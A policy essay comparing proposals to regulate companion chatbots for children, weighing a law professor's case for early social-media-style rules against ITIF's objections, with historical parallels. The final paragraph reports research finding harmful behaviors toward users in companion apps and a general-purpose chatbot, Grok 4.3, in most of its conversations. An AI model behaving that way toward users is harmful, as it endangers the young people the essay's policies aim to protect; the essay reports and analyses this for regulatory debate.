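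### Whether the lessons of social media apply

*We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, a 2025 essay by the law professor Bernstein, argues for acting early because a new technology is easy to change only for a short time. By the time the harms of social media were obvious, companies depended on keeping users online and children had built their social lives around the apps. Companion chatbots had not yet reached that point. Bernstein would adapt five kinds of social media rule to them: duties of care or loyalty, limits on addictive features, risk assessments, minimum ages and parental monitoring.

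ITIF thinks copying these rules would repeat their mistakes. It argues that age checks for everyone invade adults' privacy, that children get around bans, and that vague duties lead companies to remove helpful material. It also says a ban would cut young people off from the support that safe chatbots can offer at any hour. It prefers parental controls, industry standards and a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once for a device to signal to apps that the user is underage.

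The record only partly supports Bernstein's argument about timing. Congress passed COPPA when the commercial web was young, but companies still found ways around it. The packaging law worked even though it came 12 years after the first safety cap. Opposition does harden, though, and by 1978 cereal, toy and broadcasting companies had enough at stake to defeat the FTC together. Acting early also risks writing a bad guess into law, as Congress did when it ended COPPA's protection at 13. The packaging law avoided this by letting the regulator revise the test.

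AI companies seem to be acting sooner than social media companies did. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) notes that OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Instagram got them 12 years after Meta bought it. It also reports that 64% of American teenagers have used chatbots, so the period Bernstein described may be ending.

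ITIF is right that children evade age limits. British children gave false birthdates, and most Australian children with social media accounts still had an account weeks after the ban. But these bans applied to users and left the product in place. Magnet injuries fell when the magnets left the market. Banning a feature on minors' accounts, such as sexual role-play, removes part of the product for those users but still depends on knowing who is a minor.

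Parental controls have a worse record than ITIF suggests. Few families used the V-chip, and Bernstein adds that parents are less likely to notice what happens in a private chat with a machine. The child flag should do better because a parent would set it only once, while setting up the device. California's new law also applies during setup, but it requires the operating system to ask every user's age, so it should reach families who would never look for an optional flag.

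In California, courts have supported ITIF's objection to vague duties while leaving specific privacy defaults in force. Bernstein's proposal to restrict particular features is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a general duty of care. It also suits chatbots better than a time limit does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that a two-hour limit is harder to justify for AI because teenagers also use it for tutoring and homework.

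ITIF also wants separate rules for companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Liao and colleagues' results mostly support this, since companion apps averaged three times as many harmful behaviors per conversation as general-purpose chatbots. But Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, showed at least five harmful behaviors in 83% of its conversations, a higher share than Replika, a companion app. A rule that applied only to products sold as companions would not have covered Grok, just as the toy standard did not cover magnets sold to adults.
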